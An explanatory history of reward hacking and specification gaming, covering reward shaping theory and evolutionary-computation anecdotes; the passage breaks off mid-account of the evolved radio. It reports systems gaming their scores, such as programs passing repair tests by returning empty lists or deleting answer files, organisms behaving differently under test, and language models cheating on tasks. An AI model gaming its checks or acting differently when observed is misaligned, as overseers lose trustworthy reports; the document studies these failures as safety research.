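# Where the ideas of reward hacking and specification gaming came from

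## What the two terms mean and how their origins can be traced

Reward hacking and specification gaming are two names for a failure in which an artificial intelligence system satisfies the objective its designers wrote down but misses the purpose they had in mind. Suppose a company trains an office robot solely to earn points, one for each mess it removes. The staff make ten messes on an ordinary day, so a robot that cleans up after them earns ten points. A robot that repeatedly tips over the wastepaper bin and picks up the contents, once a minute, earns 480 points in an eight-hour shift, 48 times as many.

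Researchers have standard terms for the parts of this example. The robot is the agent, meaning anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that links each situation to an action, such as picking up paper when it is on the floor. The reward function gives the agent a number for what it does, here one point per mess. The company's intended goal is a clean office, which appears nowhere in the robot's programming. The count of messes is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designer wants. People use proxies because they are easier to measure. A counter on the gripper can log messes, while judging whether an office is clean takes cameras, a person's judgment and some agreement about what "clean" means.

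Reward hacking is getting a high score on the stated reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper that named it, described an easy solution that "formally maximizes" the objective "but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Specification gaming usually means that a system meets the "literal specification of an objective" but fails to produce the result its designers wanted, a definition from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at the AI company DeepMind.

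The two terms overlap heavily. Specification gaming is broader by definition, since it applies to any learning method, and Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification along with the reward. But Amodei and colleagues had already included examples from evolutionary algorithms in reward hacking, so the distinction is loose. Since about 2024, people have also used "reward hacking" to describe language models cheating on a task, whether or not any training reward encouraged the cheating.

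Both definitions depend on what somebody intended, so the same kind of behaviour can be a failure or a success. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared two unexpected ways of meeting a stated objective. In the first, a simulated robot arm flipped a Lego block over when it should have stacked it. The second was Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in a game against Lee Sedol. They placed such solutions on a spectrum and conceded that they had no objective way to tell the good from the bad. They also pointed out that someone who only wants to test a learning algorithm has no reason to mind a loophole, because finding it is a sign that the algorithm works.

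In a toy setting, researchers can specify what they intend. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small environments to test for problems including "reward gaming". The agent learns from a reward, while a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures whether it behaves as the designers wish. For the office robot, the reward would be the count of messes and the performance function would be the state of the office. In most real projects, nobody has managed to write down the performance function, or it is impractical to compute at every step.

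Goodhart's law, a related idea from economics, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

### Why learning and evolution both need a score

The early examples come from two branches of computing that work differently. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error while it acts. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number from the reward function, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make the total as large as possible. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight, so that the quantity to maximise, called the return, is

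G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂, r₃ are the successive rewards and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 makes distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The designer's purpose enters this formula only through the r's. If they are wrong, a perfect learner with unlimited experience will still end up in the wrong place.

In evolutionary computation, a programmer might generate a population of a hundred candidate control programs for the office robot, let each one run for a whole shift, and then use a fitness function to give each a single score. The ten highest scorers reproduce as copies with random changes, and the cycle repeats. No candidate has to learn anything during its shift. The score doesn't show which actions earned the points, so a program that happens to knock over bins passes on all its habits, useful or not. A reinforcement learner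 can pick up bin-tipping within one shift, because it receives each point just after the action that earned it.

Both procedures need a numerical score, because they have no other access to what the designer wants and no person can judge a million trials by eye. The score lets the computer rank candidates without help, but it also means that the highest-scoring candidate wins, even if it exploits a programming error in the scoring. Amodei and colleagues wrote that, for the agent, a bug in the reward function is simply part of how the environment works. Better search makes this problem worse, because a strong algorithm can find intricate tricks that a weak one may miss. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues argued that getting the specification right matters more as algorithms improve.

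### An old worry

The worry is much older than either term. It appears in the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the same worry about learning machines in 1960.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses real checkers programs that reviewed past games and changed the weights they gave to features of the game. After ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener then imagined a similar machine trained on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. In a milder example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt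 with a huge stock of bottles that can't be sold. Wiener wrote that the purpose put into the machine had better be the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

This is very close to the modern idea, but Wiener attributed much of the danger to machines acting too fast for their operators to step in. The office robot doesn't need to be fast, because it could go on tipping bins for months under a manager who looks only at the points.

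Stating an idea first also doesn't mean influencing later work. Amodei and colleagues cited many works but none by Wiener, and Krakovna and colleagues opened with Midas and a student who copies homework. Wiener's warning may have become common knowledge by then, or the later researchers may have reached the same idea by watching their own systems fail.

The history is hard to trace because several groups saw the same failure, and it is unclear which of them supplied the concept that people now use. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered it when they added extra rewards to speed up learning. People in evolutionary computation saw it in simulators and electronic circuits, and had a stock of stories about it. Theorists of very advanced AI worked out on paper that an agent might seize control of its own reward, which they called wireheading. Economists had Goodhart's law, as did writers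 on LessWrong, a web forum for the "rationalist" community, which has long been interested in AI risk.

### Four kinds of evidence

Who coined a term is the easiest thing to establish, but it reveals the least about where the idea came from. A historian can learn from a new name when some group began to need one. Amodei and colleagues presented reward hacking as a generalisation of the wireheading problem, so part of what they named already had a name. Words also change meaning, as the recent use of "reward hacking" for language models shows. A search for the word will also miss anyone who described the failure without naming it.

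Which definition later authors adopt is better evidence, since it shows what they took the concept to be. But authors often choose a definition because it is short and easy to cite, then use the term in their own way. Similar wording also proves little. The 2016 and 2020 definitions both contrast the formal objective with the designer's intent, but two people who had never read each other could easily do the same, because the failure consists of that contrast. In this case there was contact, since Amodei and colleagues thanked Victoria Krakovna, the 2020 article's lead author, for detailed feedback on the 2016 paper.

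Repeated examples are easier to trace, because their odd details tend to be repeated too. Amodei and colleagues retold the case of an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio, picking up emissions from a nearby computer. They cited work on artificial evolution from 1997 and 2002 for unexpected solutions of this sort. Their 2016 paper therefore drew on the evolutionary literature at least for illustrations, though an author can add an illustration after the idea is settled. Similarly, a collection can label cases after they were first reported. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) gathered scattered cases under a heading that was new to many of them, and the engineers who first reported them may have thought of them as bugs or jokes.

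Citations and acknowledgements leave the clearest paper trail, but they vary enormously in weight. Compare two citations in the 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues cite Goodhart for a one-sentence statement of the law, at the end of a paragraph about a robot that pours bleach down the drain because its reward depends on how much it uses. Delete the citation and the paragraph still works. They also cite Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's 2011 paper on the "delusion box", a device through which an agent can falsify its own perceptions, and they propose new experiments built on it. Delete that one and the proposal goes too. A citation count would treat the two as equal. (This doesn't prove that Goodhart's law had little influence on the authors, who may have absorbed it so thoroughly that one sentence seemed enough.)

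People also pass on ideas by talking, teaching and reading drafts. The bin-tipping robot is a good test case because the example is old. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a university textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) discussed how to score an agent that vacuums a floor. They warned in a footnote that if the score is the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. They added that the score should measure how clean the floor is, which is harder than weighing dirt. Their discussion contains the whole idea except the name, twenty-one years before the 2016 paper.

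Amodei and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up messes creates more work for itself. They do not cite the textbook, but they thank Peter Norvig for detailed feedback. Norvig may have suggested the example, one of the authors may have remembered it from a course, or they may easily have thought of it independently. Nothing in print shows which of these happened. The example has also continued to be taught. Slides for a University of Washington course in autumn 2022 propose one point per square cleaned as a performance measure, then note that the agent can repeatedly dump dirt and clean it up. A student who learned the idea there might never think to cite it.

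The people overlap as well. Orseau and Shane Legg both gave feedback on the 2016 paper, and both co-wrote the 2017 gridworlds paper with Krakovna. In a group this small, ideas can spread for years without being cited. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because this failure is easy to rediscover. The most trustworthy evidence is therefore an author's own acknowledgment, or a piece of work that could not exist without an earlier one. Amodei and colleagues, for example, say that informal online writing by two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, inspired parts of the 2016 paper.

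### The works in order of date

- 1960: Wiener warns in the journal *Science* about learning machines with the wrong purpose.
- 1975: Charles Goodhart, an economist, makes the observation about monetary policy that became Goodhart's law.
- 1994: Karl Sims evolves virtual creatures in a physics simulator.
- 1995: Russell and Norvig describe the agent that brings in dirt in order to clean it up.
- 1997: Adrian Thompson reports on the artificial evolution of physical circuits.
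- 1998: Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, with extra rewards for progress.
- 1999: Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell work out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.
- 2002: Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe the evolved radio.
- 2011: Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analyse agents that can delude themselves.
- June 2016: Amodei and colleagues list reward hacking among five practical safety problems.
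- 2016: Jack Clark and Dario Amodei publish the case of a game-playing boat that circles for points and never finishes its race.
- November 2017: Leike and colleagues release test environments that include reward gaming.
- 2018: Joel Lehman and colleagues collect anecdotes from evolutionary computation.
- 2018: David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sort Goodhart's law into variants.
- 2 April 2018: Krakovna posts the list of specification gaming examples.
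- 21 April 2020: Krakovna and colleagues publish DeepMind's article on specification gaming, by which time the list has about 60 entries.
- 2022: Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a formal definition of reward hacking.

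## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theory of reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this failure in the 1990s while trying to make their agents learn faster. In many tasks the natural reward is sparse, meaning the agent gets no reward until it finishes. An agent that starts by acting at random may never finish, and then it has nothing to learn from.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998), an article in a Danish physics magazine, illustrates the difficulty of learning from sparse feedback. An agent turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and the bicycle falls over. The agent receives a single number, the penalty for falling, and has to work out from it which turn was the mistake. Jette Randløv, then a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute, partly blamed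 sparse feedback for slow learning but also saw a great advantage in it, because whoever sets the task can specify which states are good and which are bad without knowing the right action in any of them. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program had learned this way, over more than a million games against itself. It played one opening situation differently from the experts, and analysis showed that its way was better.

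The usual remedy for slow learning was to reward the agent for partial progress, which researchers called shaping, a term from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had found that to train a rat to push a lever, he had to reward any movement towards the lever, because the rat might take far too long to push it unprompted. Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto proposed shaping as a way to speed up reinforcement learning in 1992. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, describes two more early uses. In 1994, Maja Matarić took shaping to mean designing a more complex reward function, and in 1997, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used it to turn an expert's instructions into rewards for a real robot.

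An animal trainer watches the animal and demands a little more each time, so a rat that walked back and forth in front of the lever would soon stop getting food for it. The computer version left out this adjustment, because a reward function is normally a fixed formula that gives the same reward for a step the thousandth time as the first.

### The bicycle

Randløv worked in a group led by Preben Alstrøm, and their bicycle was a computer simulation. They gave it a vertical front fork, which made the equations easier to derive but the bicycle harder to ride. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to lean sideways. While it was learning to balance, its only feedback was a penalty for falling over.

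The agent learned with an algorithm called Sarsa(λ). For each action a in each state s, the algorithm keeps an estimate, the Q-value Q(s,a), of the return that will follow. After every step it corrects the estimate in the light of what happened next:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets the size of the correction. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. The λ refers to a fading memory of recent choices. When the bicycle falls, the correction applies to the last twist of the handlebars and the ones shortly before it. Randløv wrote that this memory typically has a half-life of about 35 time steps.

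On average the agent fell about 500 times before it could balance. In one run, its longest ride in the first 151 attempts was seven metres. Randløv ended the training once the agent could stay upright for 1000 seconds.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the agent a target to reach. The target was 1000 metres from the start, according to a summary in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), and one neural network kept the bicycle balanced while another steered. A beginner would almost never reach a target that far away by chance, so they rewarded the agent for driving towards it, but they did not punish the agent for driving away.

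The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". On each lap, the bicycle earns reward while it heads towards the goal, for about half the circle, then heads away without penalty. There was nothing wrong with the learning, because circling earns reward for as long as the ride lasts, while riding straight to the goal earns only a limited amount.

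Randløv and Alstrøm did solve the combined problem of balancing and riding to a destination. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the pair's approach as a hierarchy of reward signals, an attempt to keep the extra reward separate from the basic task. The diagnosis also suggests a simpler fix, penalizing the agent for riding away from the goal, but not how large the penalty should be.

### A bonus that cancels out

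Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, settled this a year later, and for far more than bicycles. In their scheme the designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent learns from the ordinary reward plus F. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

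In a simple example, an agent on a track can be at distance 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the goal, with 10 points for arriving and γ = 1. A naive designer gives 1 point for every step closer and ignores steps back, while a designer following Ng and colleagues sets Φ = −distance.

| Move | Naive bonus | Bonus with Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|
| From distance 3 to 2 | +1 | (−2) − (−3) = +1 |
| From distance 2 to 3 | 0 | (−3) − (−2) = −1 |
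| Round trip | +1 | 0 |

With the naive bonus, an agent that rides straight to the goal from distance 3 earns 13 points, three for the steps and ten for arriving. An agent that shuttles between distances 3 and 2 has more than that after fourteen round trips and has no reason to stop. With the potential, shuttling earns nothing. Every route from distance 3 to the goal brings exactly 3 points in bonuses, however many detours it includes, so the penalty for riding away has to equal the bonus for approaching.

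The general proof rests on the same cancellation. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second also adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, as long as the ride ends in a state with zero potential or discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The agent can't change −Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the ride began. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy from that state, so their ranking doesn't change. As Klassen notes, this also means that nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

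With γ below 1, a single loop can appear to gain reward. If γ = 0.9 on the same track, the step from 3 to 2 gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2. The step back gives a penalty of 0.7, discounted to 0.63 because it comes one step later, so the round trip gains 0.57. But it also delays the ride to the goal by two steps, which reduces the total bonus for that ride from 3 to 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, a loss of exactly 0.57. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes the guarantee as meaning that no cycle of states brings a net benefit from the shaping, which is correct once the delay is counted.

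Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards other than rescaling them or adding a potential-based bonus can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. When γ = 1, a bonus that is not a difference of potentials can give different totals to two routes between the same pair of states. Someone can then construct an environment where the ordinary reward slightly favours one route but the bonus favours the other by more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

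The theorem allows any potential, including ones that don't help learning. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which would make learning easy, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent. Ng and colleagues used rough guesses instead. On one grid, the agent lost 1 point per step, and each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal would make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried a potential half that size. On a second grid, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in the right order on its way to the goal, and the potential rose with every flag.

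### Chess pieces and head starts

The flags are subgoals, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had already warned against rewarding in a well-known passage of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998). They wrote that a chess-playing agent should get a reward only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Otherwise it might find a way to take pieces even if that meant losing the game. In their view, designers should use the reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it.

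The designer can still reward captures by using a potential. Let Φ be the agent's lead in material, with γ = 1. Capturing a queen worth nine points adds 9 to the reward, and losing one subtracts 9. A finished game has potential zero, so the last move subtracts whatever lead the agent still has. The bonuses therefore sum to zero over a whole game, and a narrow win earns as much as a crushing one. The agent still gets a quick signal that captures tend to be good, which is all the designer wanted from the bonus.

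Sutton and Barto recommended giving an agent such hints through its initial policy or its initial estimates of value. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting the initial value estimates. He compared two learners with identical experiences, one that receives the shaping bonus and one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to all its Q-values. Both make the same corrections at every step, so their estimates continue to differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a given state, and nearly all the usual ways of choosing an action depend only on how the actions compare, so with those methods the two learners behave identically. Shaping of this kind therefore affects learning the way initial estimates do, and experience can gradually correct it if the designer guessed badly.

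A bad guess can still slow learning until the agent corrects it. Wiewiora warned that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take exponentially long to first find the goal. More than twenty years later, Müller and Kudenko (2025), working on the same difficulty, found that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the ordinary rewards, and that a simple shift of the whole potential can improve it.

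### The soccer robot

The other famous shaping story is about a soccer-playing robot. Possession matters in soccer, so its designers rewarded it for touching the ball. The robot stayed beside the ball and touched it as often as it could. Retellings usually credit David Andre and Astro Teller, and often describe it as a case of reinforcement learning.

In *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), Andre and Teller described their team for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition. They bred the players by genetic programming rather than training them by reinforcement learning. Genetic programming is a form of evolutionary computation in which the candidates are pieces of code. Andre and Teller had the same trouble with sparse feedback as the bicycle's designers. In a longer draft of the paper, they compared scoring even one goal to finding a needle in a haystack. Their fitness function therefore gave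 partial credit for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the opponents' half.

Neither version mentions a player that hung around the ball to collect touches, but some details would be consistent with that problem having occurred. In the draft, a kick improves a player's score only if the ball then rolls just out of kicking range, so tapping it on the spot earns nothing. Andre and Teller also ranked the components so that each one outweighed all the less important ones together. Approaching the ball counted in thousandths of a point, kicking in hundredths, and a goal for at least a full point. They wrote that once a team could score goals, the minor components had no appreciable effect. Unlike a potential, this safeguard still lets a player earn something for pointless kicks, but it limits the total to less than the value of one goal.

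They don't say whether they added these rules after seeing players misbehave, and they might sensibly have included them from the start. If the story does come from this team, then the best-known anecdote about reward shaping is partly about a fitness function. That would fit the method, because when final success is rare, an evolutionary algorithm needs partial credit as much as a reinforcement learner does. Either way, the players did evolve some surprising behavior. In the competition, the team drew with a much stronger side by using an offside trap that had evolved in practice games.

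### After the theorem

Later researchers treated the bicycle as a standard test case. Harutyunyan and colleagues reduced it to a 20-by-20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, and gave the agent 1 point for every move right or down. Over 100 attempts the agent got worse at reaching the goal because it learned to collect the bonus in a loop. With their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left forever is worth about 50 points, while going directly to the goal is worth roughly 33, including 1 point for arriving.

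The same kind of bonus did less harm in another of their tests, where the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible. They rewarded it for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Getting stuck in a loop can help there, because the task is to keep going. Even so, the agent got no bonus while it held the pole perfectly upright, so the best way to balance the pole no longer earned the highest score.

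Designers often find it hard to express their knowledge as a potential, because Φ assigns a number to each state and their advice may be about actions, such as "move right or down." Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learned a potential automatically from any bonus the designer chose, and claimed that it left the optimal policy unchanged. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a flaw in the proof. Bad advice could still lead the agent to a worse policy, and when they repaired the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. They replaced it with a simpler technique in which the advice influences the agent's choices early in training and then fades to nothing.

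Many practitioners do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successful robotics projects have used direct bonuses that can change the optimal policy. In its comparison, potential-based rewards sped up learning only a little, though they were less sensitive to how heavily the designers weighted them. An engineer who watches the robot and adjusts a weight when something looks odd, roughly as Skinner did with the rat, may get by without a theorem.

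The theorem has a larger limitation that matters more for the history of reward hacking. It shows how to add a bonus without spoiling the ordinary reward, but it can't fix an ordinary reward that is already flawed. The bicycle's designers knew they wanted the agent to arrive, and the trouble came from the bonus they added. The office robot's ordinary reward, however, is a point for each mess it cleans up, which already makes tipping over the bin the best policy. If a designer adds a potential-based bonus for moving closer to rubbish, tipping the bin remains the best policy, and the robot may discover it sooner. Subtracting a point for every mess the robot makes would stop the trick, by the same arithmetic that stops the bicycle from circling. But this changes the ordinary reward, and the designer has to notice the loophole first. Knox (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*,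 separates designing the ordinary reward from shaping it and concentrates on the reward before any shaping is added.

People who worked on shaping mostly regarded the circling as a programming mistake. Ng and colleagues wrote of well-known "bugs" in shaping procedures and traced them to bonuses of the wrong form. Wiewiora called shaping "powerful but precarious" and worried about distracting the learner. As late as 2020, Behboudian and colleagues still described the bicycle agent as "distracted". The word is a little misleading because it suggests that the agent knew the true task, when it was maximising exactly the reward it had been given. But it fits how these researchers framed the problem, as a correct task with a badly chosen hint added. By 2016, when Amodei and colleagues presented reward hacking as a safety problem without citing either the bicycle or the theorem, researchers were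 questioning the task itself.

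## Evolved creatures, circuits and programs that exploited their fitness functions

Researchers in evolutionary computation often ran into the same problem as the bicycle's designers, and for years they mostly shared the cases as funny stories. Sometimes the fitness function was flawed, like the bicycle's bonus. In other cases the fitness function was reasonable, but the winning candidate exploited a bug in the simulator or a stray signal in the laboratory.

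### Creatures that fell over

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved simulated animals made of connected blocks. A small neural network moved each creature's joints and evolved together with its body. To get creatures that could walk, Sims scored each one by its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve clever limbs or snake-like movement.

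Sims's virtual creatures were rewarded for covering ground, but they grew tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), including Sims, describe this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes. When a stiff creature topples, its middle lands about half its height away from where it started, so taller creatures covered more ground without taking a step. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving for longer. Sims fixed the test by giving each creature time to collapse at the start and rewarding only the movement after that.

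Sims's swimmers and jumpers exploited errors in the simulated physics. The simulator calculated motion in small steps, and its errors added up when something moved fast, so creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from the errors and shot through the water. Others knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims patched these faults and warned in the 1994 paper that bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". This general warning appeared in the proceedings of a computer graphics conference 22 years before a safety paper used the term "reward hacking" as a heading.

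Fixing a fitness function can also create a new loophole. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the winner was a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. So Krcah switched to measuring how far off the ground a creature lifted the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before, which looked like success until he watched them. They had a few big blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

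### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty programs. Its fitness function is the number of tests a candidate passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes got the order wrong, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed every time because it contained no numbers out of order. The researchers had written the tests with human programmers in mind, who wouldn't normally fix a sorting program by discarding the numbers.

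In another repair experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched the correct answer, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, though all of them were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks if it found nothing to compare. Every other candidate got full marks too, so this gave that candidate no advantage. The deletion looks more like a lucky accident than something refined over many generations of selection, though it is often described as a clever cheat.

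When a third group limited programs' processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers in all these projects eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

In a 1997 case, programs evolved by Robert Feldt exploited the arithmetic in a simulator. He wanted software to stop an aircraft landing on a carrier, where the plane hooks a cable and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. The goal was to stop the plane quickly with little strain on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They also differed greatly from one another, which made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator.

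When a number grows too large for the fixed space a computer stores it in, it may roll over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, goes from 65,535 back to 0. The winning programs braked so violently that the calculated force rolled over, and the simulator recorded a force of zero, as if the braking put no strain on anybody. Lehman and colleagues record no patch for this bug, but they say it led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software and refine its requirements. They add that others later counted these proposals among the important early work in search-based software engineering.

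### Organisms that played dead

The digital organisms in Charles Ofria's experiment were small programs that copied themselves and competed for room, with no fitness function in the usual sense. An organism that performed certain computing tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he needed to prevent any mutation that sped up copying. He had the system pause at each mutation, put the mutant in a separate test environment, measure how fast it copied itself, and remove it if the mutation had made it faster.

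Copying rates levelled off for a while and then started to rise again. Ofria discovered that he had been giving organisms the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the fast copiers looked harmless in the test and sped up again outside it.

Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. Copying rates still rose, because some organisms performed the useful tasks only at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of getting through the test, and half of the organisms that got through then copied themselves faster. Ofria finally dropped the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

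Ofria's case differs from the others because candidates gained by scoring low on the measurement, rather than by scoring high on a bad one. The measurement served only as a filter, and the benefit of passing it came from outside the test. The case therefore fits the term "reward hacking" awkwardly, though it fits the broader definition of specification gaming well enough.

### A million points at Q*bert

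In early 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter reported evolving neural networks to play Atari games from screen pixels, with the game's score as the fitness function. One network played Q*bert, an old arcade game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes. It finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level, and the network kept gaining points until it had nearly a million.

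Reinforcement learning researchers use the same games and scores as a benchmark, so a learning agent could in principle have found the bug too. Lehman and colleagues list the case among the bugs, but it is less clear here than in the other cases that anything went wrong. Someone who wants to see the game played properly will feel cheated, but the benchmark measures points.

### The tone detector

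Writers on AI safety repeatedly cite two experiments with real electronics. Both took place in or around the University of Sussex, and people often describe them as if they showed the same thing.

Adrian Thompson's 1996 conference paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, described a circuit that had to tell apart two tones, square waves at 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Thompson used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by sending it new settings, and he evolved the 1,800 bits of settings for a corner of 10 by 10 cells. The output was supposed to go to 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock or timing parts, and each cell passed on a signal in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time. Thompson wrote that many people had thought the task impossible.

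To score a circuit, he played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst:

fitness = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10

S₁ is the total reading over the five 1 kHz bursts, and S₁₀ is the total for 10 kHz. The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so either tone can give the high voltage. The nearly equal constants k₁ and k₂ close a loophole. When Thompson set both to 1, a circuit that just passed its input to its output got a small positive score, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two waves, and the search got stuck on that circuit. He adjusted the constants by less than 1 percent so that this useless circuit scored zero.

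The run took two to three weeks. Testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about 14 days by itself. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and after 220 generations the best one basically copied its input. By generation 3,500 the best circuit did nearly what Thompson wanted, and the last stray spikes were gone by about generation 4,100.

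Thompson fixed cells at constant values one after another to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Several of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged performance. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings, but less than retellings suggest. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson reported perfect performance over the 10 °C range the population had experienced. When he took the chip outside that range, by warming it with a light bulb or opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output flickered to the wrong value a small fraction of the time. When he moved the final population to another part of the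 chip, the best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness. Another circuit in the same population was within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. As a remedy, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

### The evolved radio

The second circuit did get a high score without doing its job. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Paul Layzell's attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. He wanted 25 kHz from ten transistors and no capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. He first rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so there was nothing for selection to favour. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. Extra rewards, added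 for the same reason, had led the bicycle to ride in circles.

The fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (L/H) × (T − |T − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency and T the target of 25 kHz. L and H are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so L/H is close to 1 for a steady wave and small for an erratic one, and k is a constant. Below 60 Hz a circuit earned only a. Layzell chose that cut-off to make sure he was detecting oscillation and not the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. He had thought about one stray signal in the room, then, but there was another.

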